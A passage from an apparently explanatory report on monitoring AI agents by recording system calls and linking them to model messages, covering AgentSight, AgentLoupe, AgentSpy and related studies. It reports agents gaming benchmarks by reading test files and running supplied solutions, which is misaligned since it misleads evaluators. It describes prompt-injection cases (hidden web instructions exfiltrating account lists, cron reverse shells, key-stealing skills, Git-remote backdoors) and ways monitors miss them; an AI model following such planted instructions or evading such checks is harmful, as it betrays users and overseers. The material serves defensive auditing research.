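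Signatures would have helped the unknown host in the kettle example only a little. Under the draft proposal, bots would sign every request, so the submission from the page's script and the one that followed the agent's click could both carry valid signatures. These would give the host good evidence of whose agent had visited, but wouldn't show which submission the agent's click had caused. If the signatures covered only the minimum parts of each request, they also wouldn't prove what either form contained.

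## AgentSight and AgentLoupe: linking model messages to system calls

A shop's server can't read the model messages behind the requests it receives. Someone who controls the computer running the agent's harness can often record those messages, along with the system calls that programs on the computer make. But the two records contain no references to each other. For example, the model might send a message with an instruction to build a program, while the kernel's log for the next minute lists hundreds of opened files and started processes with no reference to the model.

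Two research tools link model messages to system calls automatically. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) matches messages to events by process ancestry, timing and content. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead labels a conversation and passes the label on to the files, connections and processes the agent touches. Both use eBPF, so they can observe an agent without changing its code.

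### Reading encrypted model traffic

A harness normally communicates with the model's provider over an encrypted connection. An interception proxy can read this traffic by impersonating the provider. AgentSight instead copies the text inside the harness's process, before encryption or after decryption.

This works because most programs leave encryption to a library such as OpenSSL. The harness passes its request as plain text to the library function SSL_write and gets the decrypted answer from SSL_read. AgentSight attaches a uprobe to each function. A uprobe is a small eBPF program that runs whenever another program reaches a chosen point in its code. Providers usually send a model's answer in many small pieces, which AgentSight reassembles into a complete message.

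The probe has to find the two functions first. Older versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loaded the encryption library as a separate file in which the functions had names. Newer versions are a single 213-megabyte program with the library built in and the names removed. AgentSight's standard probe captured nothing from it, according to eunomia-dev's *Reverse Engineering Claude Code's SSL Traffic with eBPF* (2026), by the tool's developers. They located the functions in an open-source build of the same underlying software, which still had the names, and searched Claude Code for the same bytes. The opening bytes of SSL_write matched 13 places. The developers identified the right one by its distances from two neighbouring functions, which were the same as in the open-source build.

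Even then, a 60-second recording contained status checks and usage reports but no conversation, because nobody had submitted a new message while the recorder was running. The developers first suspected that Claude Code sent its conversations by a separate route, and examined the program at length to find it. Another attempt failed because it selected traffic from threads named "claude", while the thread that sent the traffic was named "HTTP Client". An empty record of model traffic is therefore poor evidence that the agent didn't contact its model. A tester can check the recorder by sending a known message and looking for it in the log.

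AgentSight's 512-kilobyte buffer may also truncate requests in long conversations, because Claude Code includes the whole message history in each one. A browser agent that adds a screenshot at every step could reach that limit much sooner than a coding agent that sends only text.

### Joining messages to events

AgentSight's other probes run in the kernel and record when a process starts a program, opens a file or opens a network connection. A busy computer produces too many of these events to analyse, so a filter in the kernel tracks which process started which and keeps only events from the agent's process and its descendants.

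Software outside the kernel then compares the events with the model's messages, using three signals:

| Signal | What AgentSight checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Process ancestry | Whether the agent or one of its descendants performed the action | The agent starts a shell, which starts a compiler |
| Time | Whether the action came shortly after a model message, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds | The compiler starts 200 milliseconds after the message arrives |
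| Arguments | Whether a filename, address or command in the message reappears in a system call | The message mentions "parser.c" and the compiler opens that file |

Process ancestry shows that an action came from the agent's software, but not which of fifty messages in the same session led to it. Timing suggests it was the latest one. Matching arguments are usually the best evidence, because an unusual filename is unlikely to appear in both a message and a system call by chance.

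Zheng and colleagues write that these signals together "definitively establish causal relationships", which is too strong. A common filename such as "README.md" may appear in many messages, and a program the agent started earlier can act just after a new message arrives. The researchers also don't explain how AgentSight weighs the signals when they disagree. The time window can fail even in simple cases. If the harness asks the user to approve a command and the user takes ten seconds to answer, the command runs long after the window has closed.

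After assembling a trace, AgentSight sends it to a second model with instructions to act as a security analyst. This model can detect actions that don't fit the user's request, which a fixed rule about system calls might miss. It returns a written assessment and a confidence score.

But the trace contains text from the agent's conversation, including any hostile page the agent read. An attacker could add instructions for the second model, as Koide and colleagues did with models that judged phishing pages. The confidence score is also hard to interpret, because Zheng and colleagues don't report how often assessments with a given score are correct.

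### One click and two requests

In a browser, AgentSight's time window, like TraceScope's, can include a request that the click didn't cause and miss one that it did. Suppose a user asks an agent whether a shop has a lamp in stock. The model's message contains an instruction to click "Check availability", and the harness clicks it 50 milliseconds later.

A script on the page then sends two requests. The first is a routine visitor report that the script sends every 30 seconds, and it happens to come 300 milliseconds after the click. The second is the stock query. The click started it, but the script plays a two-second animation before sending it. With a 500-millisecond window, AgentSight's timing rule would give these results:

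| Time after the model's message | Event | Actual cause | Result of the timing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | The agent clicks | The model's message | Correct link |
| 0.35 seconds | The script sends a visitor report | A timer that was already running | False link |
| 2.05 seconds | The script sends the stock query | The click | Missed link |

A three-second window would catch the stock query, but it would still include the visitor report and would catch more unrelated requests. If background requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, the probability that at least one falls within a window of w seconds is

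P = 1 − e^(−λw).

On a quiet page with one background request every ten seconds, the chance that the window contains an unrelated request is about 5% for a half-second window and 26% for a three-second window. On a page with one request per second, it rises to 39% and 95%. On a busy page, a window long enough to include the slow effects of a click will therefore nearly always include an unrelated request too.

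The other two signals don't help much here. Both requests leave through the same browser process, so they have the same ancestry. The model's message contains only the instruction to click a button, not the address the script contacts, so there is no argument to match. A coding agent's message, by contrast, often contains the exact command the kernel records a moment later.

### The hidden web page test

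Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on an attack that reached a coding agent through a web page. They asked the agent to download and build a program. The program's README file sent it to a web page where a hidden instruction presented an additional command as a necessary build step. The agent followed the instruction, read the computer's list of user accounts and sent it to a collection server.

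AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, from the first visit to the page to the transfer of the file. The second model rated the trace as a likely attack because the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal. An investigator can read 37 events in a few minutes. Unlike a log of system calls alone, the trace contains both the instruction and the transfer.

The test involved only one attack, however, and it was fairly obvious, since building a program doesn't normally require sending a list of accounts to a stranger. Zheng and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how the second model would judge an ordinary build that downloads packages and reads system files. If one session in 1,000 were hostile, then even if AgentSight caught every attack and flagged only 1% of harmless sessions, only about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

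Zheng and colleagues also used AgentSight to diagnose failures that involved no attacker. In one case, a research agent kept calling a web search tool with the wrong arguments and getting the same error. In another, six coding agents were working together, and AgentSight's trace of 3,153 events showed some agents waiting for files that others had locked. These cases suggest that the tool is useful for debugging, but they don't show how many of its links are correct.

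### Effects that come an hour later

Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight misses effects that occur outside the agent's process tree or long after the message. In their example of both, an attacker gets a coding agent to schedule an hourly job with cron, the standard Linux program for running tasks at set times. The agent writes a script and adds an entry to cron's timetable. An hour later, cron runs the script, which opens a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can send commands to the computer.

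Cron was already running when the agent started, so the agent didn't launch it, and AgentSight's filter would discard events from cron and from the shell that cron starts. Even without the filter, the connection would come an hour after the model's message, far outside any useful time window for linking the two.

AgentSight could still record the agent writing the script and the timetable entry, and its second model might flag them immediately. The gap matters most to an investigator who finds the reverse shell first and has to trace its origin.

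AgentLoupe keeps the link by attaching a label to whatever the agent touches. It reads model traffic through SSL_write and SSL_read, as AgentSight does, and recognises prompts and responses by keywords. When a process starts a new, independent prompt, AgentLoupe assigns it a number and records the number in kernel memory. Other probes then pass it on according to fixed rules:

- A new process inherits the label of the process that started it.
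- A process that writes to a file passes its label to the file.
- A process that opens or executes the file receives the file's label.
- A process that sends data passes its label to the connection, and a process that receives the data takes the label from there.

In the cron example, suppose the original conversation has label 17. The agent's process has this label, so the script and the timetable receive it when the agent writes them. An hour later, cron opens the files and receives the label too. The shell inherits it and passes it to the network connection. The investigator can then search for label 17 and find the conversation, even though the agent is no longer running.

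When Bao and colleagues ran this attack, AgentLoupe collected 165 log entries covering five exchanges with the model, and linked the reverse shell to the conversation that produced the script. A second model, which AgentLoupe uses to assess traces, rated the attack threat level 5 with a confidence of 0.95. The reverse shell connected back to the same computer, so the test didn't involve an outside server.

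The other test used AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. In one session, the agent added a rule that whenever a user made an ordinary request, it should run a command that printed "hacked". In a later session, the agent read the file and ran the command without telling the user. AgentLoupe recorded 126 log entries and linked the two sessions through the file.

The researchers argue from AgentSight's design that it would fail on both attacks, but they didn't test it and leave a direct comparison to future work. Their argument is convincing for the reverse shell, because AgentSight's filter excludes cron. It is weaker for AGENTS.md, because AgentSight could record both sessions and an investigator could search the recordings for the filename. With AgentLoupe, the investigator wouldn't need to know which file to look for.

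A hostile page can cause a delayed effect of the same kind by putting a false telephone number into a browser agent's saved memory. A label could link the two conversations if the harness keeps that memory in a local file, but there is no local file to label if the provider keeps it on its own servers.

### Wrong links and missing links

With labels, a system's designers no longer have to choose a time window, but they do have to decide when a label should spread. If a labelled process writes to a shared log that every program on the computer opens, all of those programs could end up with the label, a problem researchers call dependency explosion.

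AgentLoupe tries to limit it by starting a new chain of events for each independent prompt. When the second session in the AGENTS.md test received its own prompt, AgentLoupe gave it a new number and stored a reference to the old one. The investigator can follow the influence from one session to the other without treating them as a single conversation. AgentLoupe also prevents old labels from replacing newer ones, and users can set labels to expire. But expiry brings back part of the original problem, because an attack that waits long enough loses its label.

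Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often AgentLoupe creates wrong links or misses real ones. Their two tests show that labels can survive a delay, but both had a known path from the agent to the harmful action. Measuring accuracy would also require many ordinary sessions in which the researchers knew which events each message had caused.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, tested more often but on a narrower task. It tracks files and processes without reading model traffic. In the test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring program then read it. Two versions of the system were each run 30 times on each of two types of computer, and they reconstructed the whole sequence every time. In one recording, the system also detected a program reading a labelled file tens of seconds after the agent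 had finished. However, every run used the same scripted sequence, so the results show that the system applies its rules consistently but don't establish that those rules produce correct links in general.

One of those rules deliberately creates extra links. When a child process ends, Agent-Warden connects its activity to the parent, even if the parent never used anything the child produced. This keeps short-lived programs in the record, but it can attribute activity to a parent process that the activity did not affect.

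Links can also be missed or lost. Agent-Warden doesn't record data that programs exchange through shared memory, and a file's label can vanish if the computer restarts or runs very short of memory. AgentLoupe also keeps its labels in kernel memory, so a restart would presumably erase them unless they had been saved. A cron job survives a restart, so the attack in Bao and colleagues' example could outlast the evidence connecting it to the agent.

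There is little independent evidence of how accurate such systems are. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' actions and sources, found no benchmark that tests the complete chain of evidence. Without one, each research group can show that its tool reconstructs the cases it was designed for, but nobody can compare the tools' error rates.

### The cost of recording

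Both groups measured how much longer Claude Code took to finish three programming tasks with a recorder running. Bao and colleagues also measured AgentSight on their own computer, and ran AgentLoupe with its labels switched off to see how much time the labels added.

| Task | AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe without labels | AgentLoupe with labels |
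|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examining a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

Zheng and colleagues report that AgentSight's overhead averaged less than 3% across their three tasks. They ran each task only three times with AgentSight and three without. The code-writing task took 22.54 seconds without AgentSight and 23.64 seconds with it. Variation in the model's response time could easily account for much of that 1.1-second difference, so the overhead percentages are rough.

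Bao and colleagues ran each task five times and warn that network delays and the number of model exchanges varied between runs. The negative figure for compilation must be noise, because recording can't make a compiler faster. Still, the figure suggests that reading model traffic adds very little overhead during compilation, and that passing labels between files and processes accounts for most of AgentLoupe's 7.7%.

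None of these tasks involved a browser. A page may load dozens of scripts and images after a single model message, so the number of events per message could be much higher than in a conversation about code. But a browser agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, which would hide some of the delay. Determining the net effect would require a test on browsing tasks.

### One browser, many pages and clicks

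Separating a browser's activity by website was already a problem before language models could operate browsers. *ProPatrol* (Milajerdi, Eshete and colleagues, 2018) describes a browser with several open tabs that writes a file to disk. In an ordinary kernel log, the file appears to depend on every connection the browser has used up to that point. If the file is malicious, the investigator has to consider all of those websites as possible sources.

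The ProPatrol system divides the browser's log by website. The researchers repeatedly opened and switched tabs, and looked for the sequence of system calls that occurred every time. ProPatrol uses those sequences to estimate which site is active at each moment. It identified the correct source in all five of the researchers' attack scenarios, with an average overhead below 2%.

This wouldn't separate the kettle page's two submissions, because the script's request and the one that followed the agent's click came from the same website. ProPatrol also assumes that only one site is active at a time. That makes sense for a person looking at one tab, but background tabs can keep sending requests, and an agent may control several tabs at once.

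Labels don't solve this problem either. Suppose the shopper's request to summarise the kettle page has label 17. The harness sends commands to the browser over a local connection, so AgentLoupe's rules could pass the label to the browser. What happens next depends on whether the label also follows messages between the browser's own processes.

Chromium's network service sends requests for all of the browser's tabs and returns the contents of each response through shared memory, according to *Life of a URLRequest*. If the label reaches the network service, both of the kettle page's submissions will probably carry it, along with requests from other tabs. If it doesn't, neither submission will. In both cases, the label doesn't distinguish the script's request from the one that followed the click.

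The kernel may not even record two connections, because the network service reuses an open connection when it can. The kettle page's second submission went to the same host 18 seconds after the first, so it may have used the same connection. If so, AgentSight's probe on new connections would record one event for two submissions. A probe that reads the browser's decrypted traffic could capture both, but each would still have to be matched to its cause.

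The browser has some of the missing information. Chromium records the initiator of each request and uses it when deciding whether to attach certain cookies. A recorder inside the browser could log the initiator to separate requests from different sites. It would also need a record of clicks and running scripts to separate two requests from the same page.

Neither AgentSight nor AgentLoupe was tested on an agent that operates a browser. Their results apply best to coding agents, which often start a separate program for each command. That program has its own process number and arguments, so the kernel can record much of the model's request. A browser agent, however, may click hundreds of times without starting a program.

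### From a message to its input

Even a perfect link between a message and an action doesn't show why the model wrote the message. If AgentLoupe connected the click on the kettle page's "Full specifications" button to the right conversation, the label still wouldn't show whether the review in that conversation had influenced the click.

The label may not identify a particular message. In the reverse shell test, one chain covered five exchanges with the model. A browser agent might read twenty pages and click on each for a single user request. If one chain covers all of this, the investigator still has to use timestamps or the harness's log to find the message that led to a particular click.

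*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that tries to trace text from its source to a later tool call. It looks for shared words and passages with similar meanings, so it can detect text that the model has summarised or rewritten. On the researchers' own benchmark of 400 scenarios, its precision was 0.921 and its recall 0.935. Its F₁ was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for the closest comparable system.

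This could help if an agent copied a user's home address from an email into a forum post. A click is harder to trace because the tool call may contain only a button's number, leaving almost no text to compare with the review. A match between a source and a tool call shows where the text probably came from, but the model might have made the same call without that source.

### When the model's messages are out of reach

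AgentSight and AgentLoupe can read model traffic only on the computer where the harness encrypts it. If a tester runs the browser in a sandbox but keeps the harness on another machine, a recorder in the sandbox captures web requests and browser processes but no messages from the model. The tester can install a second recorder next to the harness, but must then match events from two computers with separate clocks and no common process tree.

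A cloud agent such as ChatGPT Agent runs both its browser and its harness on the provider's machines. Users can't install either tool there, because eBPF probes require administrator rights. The provider could install them, but it already logs the model's messages, so it would mainly gain the record of system calls.

An agent built into a local browser may send its model requests through the browser's network service, the same process that sends requests from web pages. The recorder then has to identify the model traffic by its content or destination. AgentLoupe looks for keywords. Unless it also checks the destination, a hostile page could trigger a false match by sending its own server a request that looks like a prompt. The recorder might then assign that request a new label and associate the browser's next actions with a conversation that never took place.

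AgentSight's eBPF probes can't monitor some desktop agents. The project's documentation, eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, gives the example of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor runs mostly on macOS or Windows, while eBPF recording requires Linux. Its encryption functions also lack names, and its messages use a format that AgentSight can't interpret, so even a successful capture wouldn't produce usable model messages. AgentSight instead recovers some of the conversation from the session files that Cursor saves, but this means the investigator relies on a log written by the software being checked.

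## AgentSpy: comparing what an agent reports with what it does

The harness records the agent's trajectory one action at a time. When the agent runs a script, the trajectory contains the command and any text the script printed, but usually not the files the script opened or the servers it contacted. To capture this activity, *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) runs an agent in a fresh virtual machine and records what all of the agent's programs do there.

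AgentSight tries to match each event to the model message behind it. AgentSpy, released in October 2026, summarises the whole run instead. An investigator can compare the summary with the trajectory or with other runs of the same task. AgentSpy can also check a run against rules about what an agent must never do.

### A fresh machine for every run

AgentSpy starts a new microVM for each run, using Amazon's Firecracker software. The machine boots from an Ubuntu Linux image that the researchers build once for each kind of test and then leave unchanged. A program inside the machine installs whatever the task needs, starts the recorders, runs the agent and gathers the logs. The host copies the logs out at the end.

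The recorders start after the last preparation step and stop before the first collection step, so installing software during set-up isn't mistaken for the agent's behaviour. The program gathers the logs even if the agent crashes or runs out of time, because a partial run can still be informative.

AgentSpy uses two recorders to study how an agent does a task. The Linux audit service, auditd, logs system calls from the agent's user account and the processes the agent starts. Zeek, a network monitor, logs the traffic, which lets AgentSpy translate the IP addresses in the audit log into host names. For security tests, AgentSpy instead runs Falco, which raises an alert when a system call matches one of its rules.

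Bühler and colleagues call this evidence complete at the boundary of the operating system, which is true for the programs started, files opened and hosts contacted. The audit log leaves out frequent calls that don't name a resource, including most calls on a file that is already open. It can therefore show that a program opened a file and then connected to a host, but not which bytes the program sent.

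### One action, 35 connections

In the main AgentSpy example, an agent has to find the made-up entries in a 27-entry bibliography. The harness is codex, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, and the model is GLM-5.3-flash from Z.ai. The agent has a skill, which is a folder of instructions, scripts and documents that it can load for a particular type of task. Its instructions are to search for every entry in academic databases and to check each DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) with the registry Crossref.

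The agent wrote a short program to look up seven titles at Crossref. The trajectory records this as a single action, but the system record lists 35 connections to Crossref. The researchers also made a malicious version of the skill, in which a script steals the user's private SSH keys (files used to log in to other computers) before doing the expected check.

| Action in the trajectory | What the system record adds |
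|---|---|
| The agent runs a program that looks up titles | 35 connections to Crossref |
| The agent runs the skill's Google Scholar script, which fails with an error | The script read its own file, but contacted no host and opened none of the task's files |
| In the malicious version, the agent runs a script to "refresh the metadata cache", which finishes successfully | The transfer program curl opened a private key and connected to an outside host |

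The malicious script is the clearest case for keeping a system record, since the trajectory contains one successful command and nothing about the keys. The system log doesn't contain the upload itself, but it shows curl opening a private key just before contacting a stranger's server, which curl has no ordinary reason to do. An investigator who suspected that the failed Google Scholar script had secretly sent data somewhere could also use the log to rule that out.

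The trajectory contains information that the system record lacks. In this run, the agent noticed that three entries had strange DOIs. Crossref returned only approximate matches for their titles, and the agent's web searches found nothing it could use. The agent declared the three entries fabricated and passed all nine of the task's tests. The trajectory shows that it had little evidence for this conclusion, whereas the system record alone, with more than 250 connections to databases and search engines, could suggest a thorough check.

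### How similar two runs are

The researchers ran this task three times with the same model. To compare the runs, AgentSpy lists the commands, files and hosts in each one and counts how often each appears. It then converts the counts into shares, so a long run and a short run can still match. For runs a and b, p_a(r) is the share of resource r in run a, and the similarity for one type of resource T is

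sim_T(a, b) = Σ min(p_a(r), p_b(r)) / Σ max(p_a(r), p_b(r)).

The sums cover every resource of that type in either run. The result is 1 if both runs used the same resources in the same proportions, and 0 if they had none in common. Here is the calculation for the hosts in the first two runs:

| Host | Run 1 | Share | Run 2 | Share | Smaller share | Larger share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossref | 145 | 0.829 | 125 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.829 |
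| OpenAlex | 15 | 0.086 | 30 | 0.171 | 0.086 | 0.171 |
| Semantic Scholar | 15 | 0.086 | 20 | 0.114 | 0.086 | 0.114 |
| Total | 175 | 1 | 175 | 1 | 0.886 | 1.114 |

Dividing 0.886 by 1.114 gives a similarity of about 0.79. The same two runs scored 0.67 for commands and 0.69 for files, so their overall similarity was about 0.72. Nearly all the host counts are multiples of five, which suggests one lookup produces several connection calls, so the counts are probably a poor guide to how many questions the agent asked.

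The agent behaved differently in the third run. It used curl 32 times, searched Bing and DuckDuckGo, and tried the Google Scholar script. Its commands scored only 0.36 when compared with those of either other run. All three runs passed the same nine tests, so a tester who looked only at the test results would have missed the difference.

Using shares also makes the measure insensitive to rare events. If a fourth run made the same connections as the first, plus one to a thief's server, the host similarity would be 175/177, or 0.99. AgentSpy's similarity score can help a developer find a run that took a different approach, but it would do little to expose a single theft among hundreds of ordinary connections.

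Bühler and colleagues tested the measure on 77 tasks from SkillsBench, a collection of tasks with accompanying skills. They ran each task three times with each of three models: GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3-flash. In 92.2% of comparisons, runs of the same task were more similar to each other than runs in a set that included another task. This was a fairly easy test, because they chose the other task whose skill was least similar. A hijacked run would be harder to pick out, since the agent would probably still do most of its original work.

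### Passing every test in an unexpected way

The researchers then looked at the 88 task-model pairs in which the model passed every test in all three runs of the task. Two of the researchers independently read AgentSpy's reports and flagged 16 pairs (18.2%) because the agent had done something unrelated to the task, and 15 (17.0%) because it had reached the answer without the skill's guidance.

The 18.2% figure is the share of pairs with unrelated activity in at least one run. Those 16 pairs had unrelated activity in between 16 and 48 of the 264 runs, or 6% to 18%.

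The reviewers agreed on all but two of the 88 pairs, but some of their shared judgements are debatable. They classed eight pairs as unrequested network access. One of these was the third bibliography run, in which the agent searched the web for the titles it was supposed to check. The skill didn't recommend Bing or DuckDuckGo, but the search clearly served the task. The system record shows that the agent contacted the search engines, but whether this was "unrelated" depends on how much freedom the user meant to give the agent. When the agent's intention was unclear, the reviewers went back to the trajectory.

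Other cases are less ambiguous. In six pairs the agent read the benchmark's test files, and in two it ran the solution supplied with the task. A correct answer is weak evidence of an agent's ability if the agent may have taken it from these files. The agent evidently had access to them, so the problem is due to the test set-up as well as the model.

All six cases of reading the tests involved DeepSeek's model, which contributed only 27 of the 88 pairs. If the six cases had been spread at random among the pairs, the chance of all six involving that model would be about 1 in 1,800. This is good evidence of a difference between the models, though somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because nobody predicted the pattern in advance. The review covered only successful runs, which may also have raised the number of cases, since reading the tests makes an agent more likely to pass them.

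### What a shared harness rules out

All three models ran in codex, so a difference between harnesses can't explain why only one model read the tests. This control matters because the harness can greatly change a model's results. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave three models 500 programming tasks in two harnesses. Mistral's Devstral 2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in one harness and 34.9% in the other.

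Even with a shared harness, the comparison isn't completely fair. OpenAI makes both Codex and GPT-5.6 Terra, and the other two models may be less suited to Codex's tools. The reviewers also looked only at tasks that each model had passed, so the tasks differed between models. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 40 tasks in all three runs and GLM-5.3-flash passed 21. Separating the model from the harness more fully would require running every model on the same tasks in several harnesses.

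### Rules over system calls

Reviewing whole runs by hand takes time, and a theft can involve just two system calls. AgentSpy's security analysis therefore checks each call against four classes of rules.

| Class | Example of a call that raises an alert |
|---|---|
| Reading credentials and secrets | Opening a private key in the user's SSH folder |
| Changing files outside the agent's workspace | Deleting a document in another folder |
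| Running untrusted programs or gaining privileges | Starting a program from a temporary folder |
| Contacting untrusted hosts | Connecting to a server that isn't on the task's allow list |

An alert lists the rule, the system call and the process responsible. The rules always give the same result for the same calls, and an attacker can't influence them with text, which is an advantage over the second model that assesses AgentSight's traces. However, fixed rules don't take into account what the user asked for. If a task needs a server that isn't on the allow list, someone has to add it.

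The choice of rules matters because Falco's standard ones work badly on agents. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, applied them to a large collection of agent sessions. Picking whichever session matched more rules would identify the malicious one in a malicious-harmless pair about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers attribute the poor result to the rules having been designed to monitor servers. Bühler and colleagues replaced the standard rules with their own.

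### Fifty runs with and without the instruction

To test the rules, Bühler and colleagues took five attacks from Skill-Inject, a benchmark of malicious skills. The attacks stole data, destroyed data, disrupted the computer, installed malware or set up a backdoor. Each skill included instructions for the agent to run a script, and only the script contained the harmful commands. They ran the agent on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because earlier research had found it easy to attack this way.

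The researchers ran each task five times with the instruction and five times without it, for 50 runs. They left any malicious script in the skill's folder in both conditions. The scripts created a marker file when they ran, so the researchers could tell without relying on Falco whether an attack had taken place.

| | Runs | Attack carried out | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the instruction | 25 | 18 | 14 |
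| Without the instruction | 25 | 0 | 0 |

In the control runs, the agent never carried out an attack without the added instruction, even with the script in the folder. It's therefore reasonable to attribute all 18 attacks to the instruction rather than to the task, the script's presence or the model's ordinary habits. Attribution is much harder on the kettle page, where an agent might click "Full specifications" for its own reasons.

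The experiment doesn't establish how suspicious the model was of the script, because an agent might run almost any script that a skill recommends. A third set of runs, with an instruction to run a harmless script, would help to distinguish that tendency from a failure to recognise danger. The test also used only one model and one harness, so the figure of 18 in 25 applies only to that combination.

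AgentSpy detected all 14 attacks of the first four types and none of the four backdoors. The backdoor script added a remote to the project's Git settings, which is another server the user could later send the project's code to. The settings file was inside the agent's workspace, where the rules allow changes, and the agent never sent anything to the new server during the run. A broader audit log could have recorded the change, but none of the four classes of rules forbade it.

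Bühler and colleagues suggest a rule that flags any new remote when the task gives no reason to add one. This would catch the backdoor they tested, but an attacker could still change another file in the workspace, such as a build script that the user will run the next day. Detecting that change would require another rule or a person who checks every changed file.

### What so few runs can support

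AgentSpy raised no alert in the 25 control runs or in the seven runs where the agent didn't follow the instruction. With no false alarms in 32 runs, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 9% by the 3/n rule.

Even this bound is optimistic, because it assumes the runs were independent, although they came from only five tasks. Repeated runs of the same task tend to have similar results. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, one agent solved a task on its first attempt 34.4% of the time. If every attempt at every task had independently had that chance of success, the agent would have solved 88% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. It actually solved 52.9%, because it failed some tasks nearly every time. Similarly, we learn less about AgentSpy's false alarms from 32 runs of five tasks than we would from single runs of 32 different tasks.

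The recall of 0.78 (14 of 18) is just as sensitive to the choice of tasks. It averages perfect detection of four attacks with complete failure on the fifth. If g is the share of attacks that resemble the backdoor, and these results hold for the rest, then

recall = 1 − g.

AgentSpy's recall would be 90% if one in ten attacks were a backdoor, and 50% if half were. An attacker who had read the rules could use only backdoors and reduce recall to zero. The 14 successful detections involve only four scripts, so they are limited evidence that AgentSpy would detect other kinds of data theft or malware.

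As with TraceScope's alarms, the usefulness of these alerts depends on how common attacks are. Imagine that a company applies the rules to 10,000 agent sessions a day, and that the agent carries out an attack in 10 of them. With a recall of 0.78, the company would get about eight correct alerts. The number of false ones depends on a rate that the experiment barely pins down:

| False-alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
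|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 8 | 899 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 10 | 44% |

All three rates are consistent with 32 runs without an alert. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, the researchers would need about 3,000 independent harmless runs without an alert. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, because intrusions are rare, the false-alarm rate is what limits the usefulness of intrusion detectors in general.

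The results look better for auditing a skill before anyone relies on it, which is the use Bühler and colleagues suggest. A reviewer who checks 50 new skills could tolerate four or five false alerts. The larger risk is that an attack doesn't happen during the audit. The agent ignored the malicious instruction in 7 of 25 runs, so a single run would often have made a dangerous skill look safe. If every attack had the same 72% chance of happening in each run, three runs would reduce the chance of never seeing it to about 2%. Extra runs wouldn't reveal an attack that a script delays until after the audit.

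Setting a model's temperature, which controls randomness in its choice of words, to zero doesn't remove the need for repeated runs. When Bjarnason and colleagues did this, results still varied from run to run about as much as they had at a higher temperature. They attribute this to small numerical differences in how the model's servers process requests, and to variation in the environment. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

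Small samples also limit what we know about AgentSpy's effect on speed. The researchers ran 12 tasks ten times with the recorders and ten times without, and found no significant difference in running time. But the times varied so much between runs that the test could have detected only a large slowdown.

### Combining the two records

King and colleagues compared trajectories and system records more broadly, using a collection of 4,047 sessions that covers 17 types of attack. For each session, they kept the system calls, the agent's transcript and the list of tools the agent could use. They gave ten detectors the system calls alone, the other two records alone, or all three together. Each score below is the probability that a detector ranks a malicious session as more suspicious than a harmless one, averaged over the ten detectors. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

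| Attack | Transcript, prompt and tool list | System calls | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool quietly copies a password into a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Injected content makes the agent run a shell command | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Retrieved text contains a planted reference | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| An attacker manipulates the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

A stolen password may leave no trace in the transcript, because the tool that reads the password doesn't report doing so. A planted reference affects the text the agent reads and writes, but the computer makes much the same system calls whether the reference is genuine or planted. The same would apply to a browser agent that repeats a false telephone number from a web page.

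These scores don't measure how often both records miss an attack. King and colleagues counted a session as malicious only if the attack's effect appeared in the evidence they captured. If an attack worked without leaving such evidence, they would have counted the session as harmless or excluded it. Detectors trained on these labels may therefore score higher here than they would against an attacker who avoids both records.

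### A refusal in the log

An agent's report can mislead an investigator even when the agent isn't hiding anything. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) also run skills in a sandbox to find malicious ones. They instruct their agent, which uses Claude Opus 4.8, to skip any dangerous step and write down what it skipped. The agent may therefore report that it refused to send the user's passwords to a server.

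A program that searches the output for mentions of stolen passwords would flag this refusal as an attack. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that a reported refusal doesn't show that the refused action took place. They count it as evidence about the skill only if they can find the corresponding instruction in the skill's files. They give a claim without that support less than half the weight of an action the recorders captured.

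A refusal also doesn't prove that the attack failed. In the malicious bibliography skill, the agent could run the script to refresh the cache without knowing that it was stealing keys. If the agent then read an open request to upload the keys and refused it, the trajectory would contain a clear refusal and one harmless-looking command, even though the keys had already been stolen. The investigator needs the system record to find out what ran.

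Evidence from real runs seems to improve detection. When Truong-Le and colleagues' system judged 140 skills from their contents alone, it caught 54 of the 80 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 21 of the 60 harmless ones. With evidence from the sandbox, it caught 63 and wrongly flagged five. The improvement can't be attributed to system calls alone, because the sandbox evidence also included the agent's output, network traffic and changes to files. The researchers ran each skill only once, and caution that a run without malicious activity doesn't prove a skill is harmless.

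### From skill files to web pages

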